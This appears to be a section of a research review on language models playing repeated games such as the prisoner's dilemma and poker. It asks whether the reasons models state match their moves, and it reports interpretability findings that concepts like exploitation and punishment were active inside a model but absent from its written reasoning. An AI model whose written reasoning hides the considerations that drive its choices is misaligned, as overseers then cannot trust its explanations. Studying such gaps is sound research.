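*From Apology to Action* comes closer to studying repair directly. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 read about a round that had just ended, decided whether to apologise, and chose a reason from a list that included remorse, repairing trust and future benefit. They often chose repairing trust. But the prompts described a repeated game without giving the number of rounds left, so the answers can't show whether having little time left affected the models' choices.

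The same study shows that repair need not take time. In one experiment, a model that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. After exploiting a cooperative partner, Mistral took points in all 30 trials, GPT-5.5 in 29, Claude in 14 and Gemini in 8. The model had 0 penalty points and its partner had 10, so a transfer of 5 would equalise them, and Gemini took exactly 5 on average when it took any. A player with this option could compensate its partner even after the last round, so it would not be too late for repair.

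### An experiment that could isolate the motive

An experimenter would need a situation in which worrying about irreparable damage leads to different choices from wanting points, being fair or following familiar advice. In the worked case, a player with a lasting record should cooperate at every stage, and so would a player who simply likes to cooperate. The case would have to be changed so that defection is worthwhile when there is time to repair the damage.

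Making the partner forgive after one round of punishment and raising the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 2 would achieve this. A player who defects before the last round would then gain 2 points from defecting and lose only 1 from the punishment.

The experimenter would vary three things:

- **Rounds left.** The present round is either the last or has four more after it.
- **Repair.** The partner either forgives after one round or defects for the rest of the game.
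- **Record.** The program either deletes the record when the game ends or shows it to the next partner. In the second case, the model loses 5 points in its next game if this partner has not forgiven it.

The model would see several rounds of mutual cooperation and make a single choice. A program would play any remaining rounds for it, defecting while the partner punishes and cooperating otherwise, so that the model's plans for later rounds couldn't affect the comparison. Four of the eight combinations are enough to separate the motives. The record is deleted in all four except the one in the last column.

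| Motive | Four rounds left, partner forgives | Four rounds left, partner never forgives | Last round, record deleted | Last round, record kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Net points from defecting* | *+1* | *−2* | *+2* | *−3* |
| Earning points | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Not leaving trust broken | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Returning the partner's cooperation | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
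| Following the advice to cooperate early and defect last | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

A model whose motive is repair for its own sake would defect when the damage to its reputation can be repaired and cooperate when it can't, even if nobody will see the record. No other motive in the table predicts this combination. If the model cooperates in the last round only when the record is kept, it is probably protecting its later earnings.

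The prompt should state that nothing follows the last round. Otherwise, a model that cooperates because it overlooked the ending could be mistaken for one that is returning its partner's cooperation. The experimenter should also check that the model can work out the payoff of each choice. Adding a version in which the partner has just defected would help identify models that cooperate whatever happens.

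The prompt should avoid words such as "trust" and "reputation", which might suggest the motive to the model, and its wording should vary between trials. Half of the trials could ask for a move and a reason, and half for the move alone, in case explaining a choice changes it. In the trials with reasons, the experimenter should count "there is no time to put this right" separately from "this will help me later", because both could otherwise be mistaken for concern for reputation.

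A useful check would be to let the model hand points back to its partner immediately after the last move, so that it could repair the damage with no rounds left. A model that had cooperated only because it was too late for repair might then defect and compensate its partner, provided that it still came out ahead. If it gained 2 points by defecting and returned 1, it would be better off but its partner would still be 2 points short, so the prompt would have to specify how much compensation is enough for the partner to forgive it.

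Researchers with access to a model's internal workings could also examine its reasoning as it is written. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) estimates, after each sentence of reasoning, how likely a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 is to defect. The same method could show whether that probability falls when the model writes that it has no time to repair its reputation, or was already low before then.

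## Whether the motives models state match what they choose

Language models usually give plausible reasons for their moves, but the reasons are weak evidence of why they made them. Suppose a model cooperates and writes that it wants to keep its partner's cooperation in later rounds. A researcher can ask three things about this motive:

- Does it support the move? It does if the game is likely to last long enough for the partner's cooperation to be worth more than the gain from defecting.
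- Does it predict what the model does in other conditions? A model with this motive should defect when there are no later rounds.
- Does it cause the move? If so, changing or removing the reason should change what the model does.

A model could choose a move first and then write a reason that fits it, so a stated reason can support a move and predict later ones without causing any of them. Most studies of stated motives have only counted how often each reason appears.

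### GPT-4 and reputation building

Guo (2023), in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, had copies of GPT-4 play a five-round prisoner's dilemma and explain each move before making it. Guo prompted each copy to act like a human who cares about maximising payoffs and thinking strategically, and gave it a third trait, either "fairness concern" or "selfishness". GPT-4 then sorted the explanations by motive, and Guo reviewed a sample by hand.

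In the first four rounds, more than 95% of the explanations for cooperating mentioned reputation building, the hope that cooperating now would encourage the partner to cooperate later. Fewer than 20% showed altruism, which Guo defines as concern for the other player's payoff.

Two fair players cooperated in 99% of their moves and two selfish players in 9%. One changed phrase in the prompt caused this difference, which was already there in round one. The copies that cooperated mostly wrote about reputation, and building a reputation is a good reason to cooperate early in a game. But it can't explain which copies cooperated, because in round one every copy had the same payoffs and the same number of rounds ahead, and therefore the same reason to build a reputation.

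The motive also fails to predict what happens in the fifth and last round. Pairs of fair players defected only 6 times in 1,000 moves over the whole experiment, so they cooperated in at least 194 of their 200 last-round moves. If the motive were driving their choices, cooperation should have collapsed in that round, because a reputation with the partner is no longer useful then.

Guo examined all 207 cases of last-round cooperation and found at least one error of judgement in about 80% of the explanations. Some copies wrote that defecting might make the partner defect in the same round, although both players chose at the same time. Others cited possible retaliation after the game had ended. One copy wrote that defecting would give the highest payoff and that "there's no risk of retaliation", but cooperated, citing established trust and the risk that the partner would defect too.

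Guo also counts it as an error to call mutual defection a risk, which seems too strict because the partner might defect. The mistake is to treat that possibility as a reason to cooperate, since defecting earns more even when the partner defects. The fairness instruction may also have been enough to produce cooperation without any of these mistakes.

Stated motives and moves matched better in Guo's other game, the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a share of 100 dollars, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. The same two players met for five rounds, so a responder could reject a low offer in the hope of better ones later. Responders stopped doing this when they also stopped expecting it to work. Rejections peaked in round three, and all 72 explanations for them mentioned the prospect of better offers. Responders rejected only one offer in round five. Fewer than 10% of responders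 who accepted 30 dollars or less in the first two rounds mentioned that few rounds remained, compared with about 80% in the last two.

### Sorting reasons into categories

Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2, one of the models they were testing, to check the models' written reasoning for fifteen kinds of justification. One answer could contain several. The most common reasons it found for cooperating were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy.

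These reasons reveal little about a model's motives because the prompt instructed every model to maximise its own points. A model can give the same justification for defecting in a single game and for cooperating in a repeated one.

Attempts to influence the other players' later behaviour are more informative. The models often mentioned influence and trust when games were repeated or when strangers could see their records, but hardly ever when players could instead delegate their moves to a mediator or sign contracts with payments attached. Influence matters most when someone can respond in a later round, so the models gave this reason in the games where it was most relevant. They occasionally mentioned reciprocity with a returning partner, but not with strangers, and these mentions came mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

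The differences between models are harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 mentioned influence over other players least often, which Tewolde and colleagues regard as a disadvantage in long-term thinking. But in the repeated prisoner's dilemma it earned 1.82 points per round, at least as many as any other model. It may have considered its influence without mentioning it, or played well without considering it.

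Affonso looked at vocabulary instead of categories. The Gemini 3 models often used "trust" and "reputation" through round nine of the ten-round games, then switched to "strategic" and "defect" in round ten, when they also stopped cooperating. The options were labeled with neutral letters, so the models supplied the word "defect" themselves.

The change in wording fits a model that builds a reputation and then exploits it, but it also fits a model that writes about whichever move it is going to make, since an explanation for defecting will usually contain the word "defect". Word counts also can't distinguish "I want to keep their trust" from "trust no longer matters". Comparing how often the models mentioned the end of the game in round ten with how often they mentioned it when they defected earlier would be more informative.

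The sample responses printed in a paper can also be misleading. Affonso presents three responses to the same history of play as representative. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates after a defection, saying that mutual cooperation "benefits us both in the long run". But across the cooperation games, the model almost always retaliated.

In another case, GPT-5 Nano defects and cites the opponent's repeated defections. Those defections made almost no difference to its choice, because it hardly ever cooperated after a partner cooperated either. The explanation is consistent with the move, but a reader who relied on it would wrongly expect GPT-5 Nano to cooperate with cooperative partners.

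### Explanations that mention the end of the game

The tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* produced almost 32,000 explanations. Payne and Alloui-Cros had a Gemini Flash model and Claude 3 Haiku each code the same random sample of about 3,200. The coders recorded whether each explanation mentioned the time horizon (the rounds left or the chance of stopping) and whether it considered the opponent's likely strategy.

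The table shows how often the players mentioned the horizon, and how often they cooperated when they mentioned it and when they didn't. It includes only explanations on which both coders agreed.

| Players and chance of stopping | Mentioned the horizon | Cooperated when mentioning it | Cooperated otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 10% | 65% | 87% of 696 | 85% of 381 |
| Google, 25% | 55% | 62.5% of 120 | 82% of 98 |
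| Google, 75% | 99% | 1% of 146 | 0% of 2 |
| Google, 10%, random player added back | 91% | 93% of 213 | 14% of 22 |
| OpenAI, 10% | 58% | 93% of 380 | 87% of 272 |
| OpenAI, 25% | 43% | 82% of 55 | 78% of 74 |
| OpenAI, 75% | 30% | 100% of 3 | 100% of 7 |
| OpenAI, 10%, random player added back | 67% | 89% of 120 | 73% of 59 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always mentioned the horizon and almost always defected when the game had a 75% chance of stopping. GPT-4o mini mentioned the horizon in three of ten explanations and cooperated in all ten. These explanations match how the models played, since only Gemini responded to the higher chance of stopping. But ten explanations is a very small sample, and only two of Gemini's left out the horizon, too few to compare with the rest.

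The gap for Google's models at 25% may come from mixing two models. A tenth of the moves in the tournament with the newer models would be about 173 across both companies, but the table has 218 for Google alone. It must therefore also include the older Gemini 1.5 Flash, which cooperated much less than its successor. If the older model also mentioned the horizon more often, mentioning the horizon would be associated with less cooperation even if it had no effect on the models' choices.

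The largest gap, 93% against 14%, is based on 22 explanations. A player whose partner keeps defecting can justify retaliation without mentioning the horizon. The partner's moves may therefore have determined both what Gemini wrote and what it chose.

Claude 3 Haiku, which also played in one tournament, mentioned the horizon in every coded explanation. Such mentions can reveal little about what the model will choose, as two examples against the random player show. In one, Claude called a 10% chance of the game stopping a "high probability", concluded that immediate points mattered most and defected. In the other, it cited the same 10% chance in arguing for a long-term relationship and cooperated with a partner who had just defected.

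Several of the study's totals also conflict. Payne and Alloui-Cros write that Gemini considered time in 94% of its explanations and the OpenAI models in 76%, but the counts in the table add up to 70% and 58%. For OpenAI at 25%, the table includes 129 explanations, while the corresponding table on the opponent's strategy includes 314. For Google at 10%, the figures are 1,077 and 215. The coders agreed on about 85% of explanations for both questions, so their disagreements can't explain differences this large.

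### Whether the explanation is the decision

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that an explanation is the decision-making process made visible, not a justification added afterwards. They are right that the explanation could affect the move, because the prompt asked for the explanation first and a language model generates each piece of text from the text before it.

This doesn't show that the stated reasons affected the choice. A model could favour a move before it starts writing, then produce reasons for it. Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that explanations made up after the fact wouldn't vary so closely with moves and events. But a model that is good at justifying its choices would write different explanations for different moves, so we would expect close correlations in either case.

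One of the strongest correlations is partly a product of the coding. After an opponent defected, the OpenAI models retaliated 76% of the time when they considered the opponent's strategy and never when they didn't. But Claude 3 Haiku coded almost any reference to the opponent's past moves as considering its strategy, even "they defected, so I will defect". The group in which both coders found no such consideration therefore leaves out most of the retaliation that a model explained by the opponent's behaviour.

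Mistakes are better evidence of whether a model acts on its stated reasons. In a match with a 75% chance of stopping after each round, Gemini estimated that play would last four rounds, and it cooperated. Four rounds would have been correct for a 25% chance of stopping. Cooperating with a grim-trigger partner is worthwhile in a match of that length, so Gemini's reason supports its move if we accept the miscalculation.

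Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini would probably have defected without the miscalculation. This is plausible, because Gemini's explanation was the only one of the 146 coded explanations mentioning the horizon at 75% that led to cooperation. But they don't report how many of the other 145 contained the same miscalculation. If many did and still led to defection, the miscalculation probably didn't cause the cooperation. Researchers could test this directly by correcting the number in the explanation and having Gemini finish the answer again.

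In another case, an OpenAI model wrote that both players had cooperated in all four previous rounds, although its partner had defected in the fourth, and then cooperated. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that a model deciding from the real history would have been more likely to defect. However, the model may have misread the history before it wrote anything, which would explain both the false statement and the move.

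GPT-4o mini had the odds right when it argued for building trust at 75%, but its argument has a different problem. The expected number of later rounds was only a third, so keeping the partner's trust was worth about 0.67 points, compared with 2 points for immediately defecting on a cooperating partner. Building trust was therefore too weak a reason to cooperate, and it remains unclear why GPT-4o mini did so.

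### Following a belief from sentence to sentence

Researchers can learn more about what causes a model's choices by interrupting or changing its reasoning. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube did this with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, whose internal workings are open to inspection. The model played 50 games against each of five programs, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt listed the ten most recent rounds and gave the chance of another round as 70%, but each game lasted thirty rounds.

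The researchers split the reasoning for each move into sentences. After each sentence, they cut the text off and asked the model, in multiple-choice form, which of the five strategies the opponent was using and whether to cooperate or defect. They measured the probability the model gave each answer to track how its belief about the opponent and its preferred move changed as the reasoning went on.

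| Opponent | Correct opponent, before → after reasoning | Probability of the best move, before → after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% → 88% | 0.27 → 0.83 |
| Always defect | 91% → 96% | 0.34 → 0.94 |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 0.32 → 0.87 |
| Grim trigger | 10% → 21% | 0.41 → 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 0.71 → 0.35 |

Reasoning improved the model's play against four opponents and made it much worse against tit-for-tat. Before reasoning, the model gave cooperation a probability of about 0.7 against each of the first three opponents in the table, and a similar probability against tit-for-tat. After reasoning, it favoured defection against every opponent. This improved its play against the first three because defection is the best reply to them. Defection was also the best move in most rounds against grim trigger, because the model had usually set off the punishment early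 on.

Against tit-for-tat at these odds, steady cooperation earns an average of 10 points, alternating between defection and cooperation earns 9.8, and constant defection earns 7.3. Cooperation remains the best move even after the model has defected.

If a model's answer changes after it reasons, that is good causal evidence that the reasoning text matters, because the model and the history of the game are the same in both cases. The comparison doesn't identify which part of the text changed the answer, and a model that normally reasons may behave unusually when it has to answer without reasoning.

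The model's belief about its opponent generally settled before its choice of move. Against a constant defector, the belief reached its final value 29% of the way through the reasoning, and against tit-for-tat 88% of the way through. The probability of defecting reached its final value about 98% of the way through. For every opponent, changes in belief also predicted later changes in the preferred move better than the reverse. The researchers didn't change the belief to see whether the move changed, so something else in the text could have changed the belief first and the move slightly later.

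The model didn't always need a correct belief about its opponent to choose well. It identified the random player in only 26% of rounds but still gave the best move, defection, a probability of 0.87, because it also tended to defect when it was unsure.

The model's failure against tit-for-tat shows that a reason can support a move but rest on a false belief. After both players had defected for several rounds, the model increasingly believed that its partner always defected, and defecting makes sense against such a partner. The average probability it assigned to its partner playing tit-for-tat fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, while its own probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73.

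Ten rounds of mutual defection look the same against a constant defector as against tit-for-tat, so the history often couldn't show which one the model was playing. The model could have tested its belief by cooperating once, which would lose 1 point against a constant defector but gain about 3.7 points against tit-for-tat if both then kept cooperating. The test is therefore worthwhile if the player thinks the chance of tit-for-tat is above about 21%. The model's average estimate of 0.43 is well above this, but it combines games in which the model was nearly sure of tit-for-tat with games in which it had almost ruled it out.

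In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong answer, the model had given the right one earlier. Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe this as retracting a correct belief. In one round, the model was confident that it faced tit-for-tat, then returned to one of its own old defections and abandoned the idea within a few sentences. But the model often switched back and forth between answers, and it started with the right one about half the time, so many traces would contain the right answer even if the model had never firmly believed it.

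### Removing sentences

To find out which sentences mattered, the researchers removed one at a time and measured how much the model's word predictions changed in each later sentence. Nearby sentences affect each other more, so they compared each change with the average for sentences the same distance apart. They counted a later sentence as dependent on the removed one only if the change was at least eight times that average.

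In a game against an opponent who always cooperated, one important sentence in the model's reasoning noted that the opponent had cooperated in almost all rounds. When researchers removed that sentence, the model's predictions changed in the later sentences that identified the type of opponent, which is causal evidence of the sentence's influence.

However, they measured the effect on later sentences, not on the final move. They also left the rest of the original reasoning in place, so a later sentence that repeated the removed point could preserve the decision, and the model had no chance to write a different continuation. To connect a stated motive to a choice, an experimenter would have to remove the motive wherever it appears, let the model continue from there and record whether it still makes the same move.

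### Concepts that stay out of the text

A model might also use ideas that it never writes down. Tirapongprasert and colleagues looked for these with the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words a model's internal activity makes more likely, including words that may appear much later. They recorded the twenty highest-ranked words at every position in the reasoning and grouped the relevant ones into seven families.

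Words for punishment and retaliation appeared internally but never in the written reasoning in 70.6% of rounds. The figure was 73.9% for exploitation and 96.9% for a family of words that included "vulnerable", "sucker" and "naive". It was only 2.4% for reciprocity, probably because the model often named tit-for-tat in its text. In one game, words related to exploitation appeared internally about 600 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model first wrote one.

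The written reasoning is therefore probably incomplete, but the percentages may overstate the gap. The researchers searched the text for particular words, so they would miss a description of punishment that uses none of them, such as "if I defect, they will defect next time". A long trace also gives a word many chances to enter the top twenty at least once.

The punishment words don't follow the actual threat of punishment very closely either. The researchers divided each trace into forty parts and counted how many contained a punishment word.

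| Opponent | Parts of the trace with punishment words |
|---|---|
| Random | 74% |
| Tit-for-tat | 70% |
| Grim trigger | 68% |
| Always cooperate | 59% |
| Always defect | 56% |

The random player came first, although it never punishes anyone. This may be because its unexplained defections look like punishment to a model that doesn't know the opponent's strategy. The words could also reflect uncertainty about the opponent more than a calculation of future losses.

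These readouts are correlational. Nobody suppressed the punishment words inside the model and checked whether it then defected more, and Tirapongprasert and colleagues leave such experiments to future work. A concept can be active in a model because the topic is relevant, without affecting what the model chooses.

### How to find the stated decision

Whether models seem to do what they say they will do depends on how researchers measure it. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied this in poker, where a program can calculate a reasonable move for every hand. Wang compared two ways of identifying a model's stated decision. The first was to search its free text for phrases such as "should raise" and take the last match. The second was to read a separate line on which the model had to name its decision.

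| Model | Mismatch between statement and action, free text | Mismatch, separate line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |

Most of the apparent inconsistency came from the search method. A model that weighs several moves mentions all of them, and the last isn't necessarily the one it recommends. Findings about motives also depend on how the explanations are coded. Payne and Alloui-Cros's two coders read the same explanations but found that players had considered the opponent in 73% and 85.5% of them, because only one coder required a definite hypothesis about the opponent's strategy.

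The low mismatch on the separate line shows only that models carry out the decision they have just named. Wang also tested whether that decision followed from the reasoning, by having the models write down their estimated chance of winning, the share of the pot they would have to pay to stay in, a rule for comparing the two, and their decision. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 0.42 and 0.167 and repeated a rule to raise when the first number exceeded the second by more than 0.05. It then decided to call, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

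About a third of Haiku's classifiable errors were of this kind, compared with 8% for a DeepSeek reasoning model. Of Haiku's 218 misapplications, 99.5% were more cautious than the rule. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and not comment on the quality of the hand, misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions, so part of the problem was a tendency to override the rule.

At a 75% chance of stopping, GPT-4o mini's explanation also stated the odds correctly but drew a conclusion they don't support, and the model's move followed that conclusion. Comparing only the stated decision with the move would not reveal the error.
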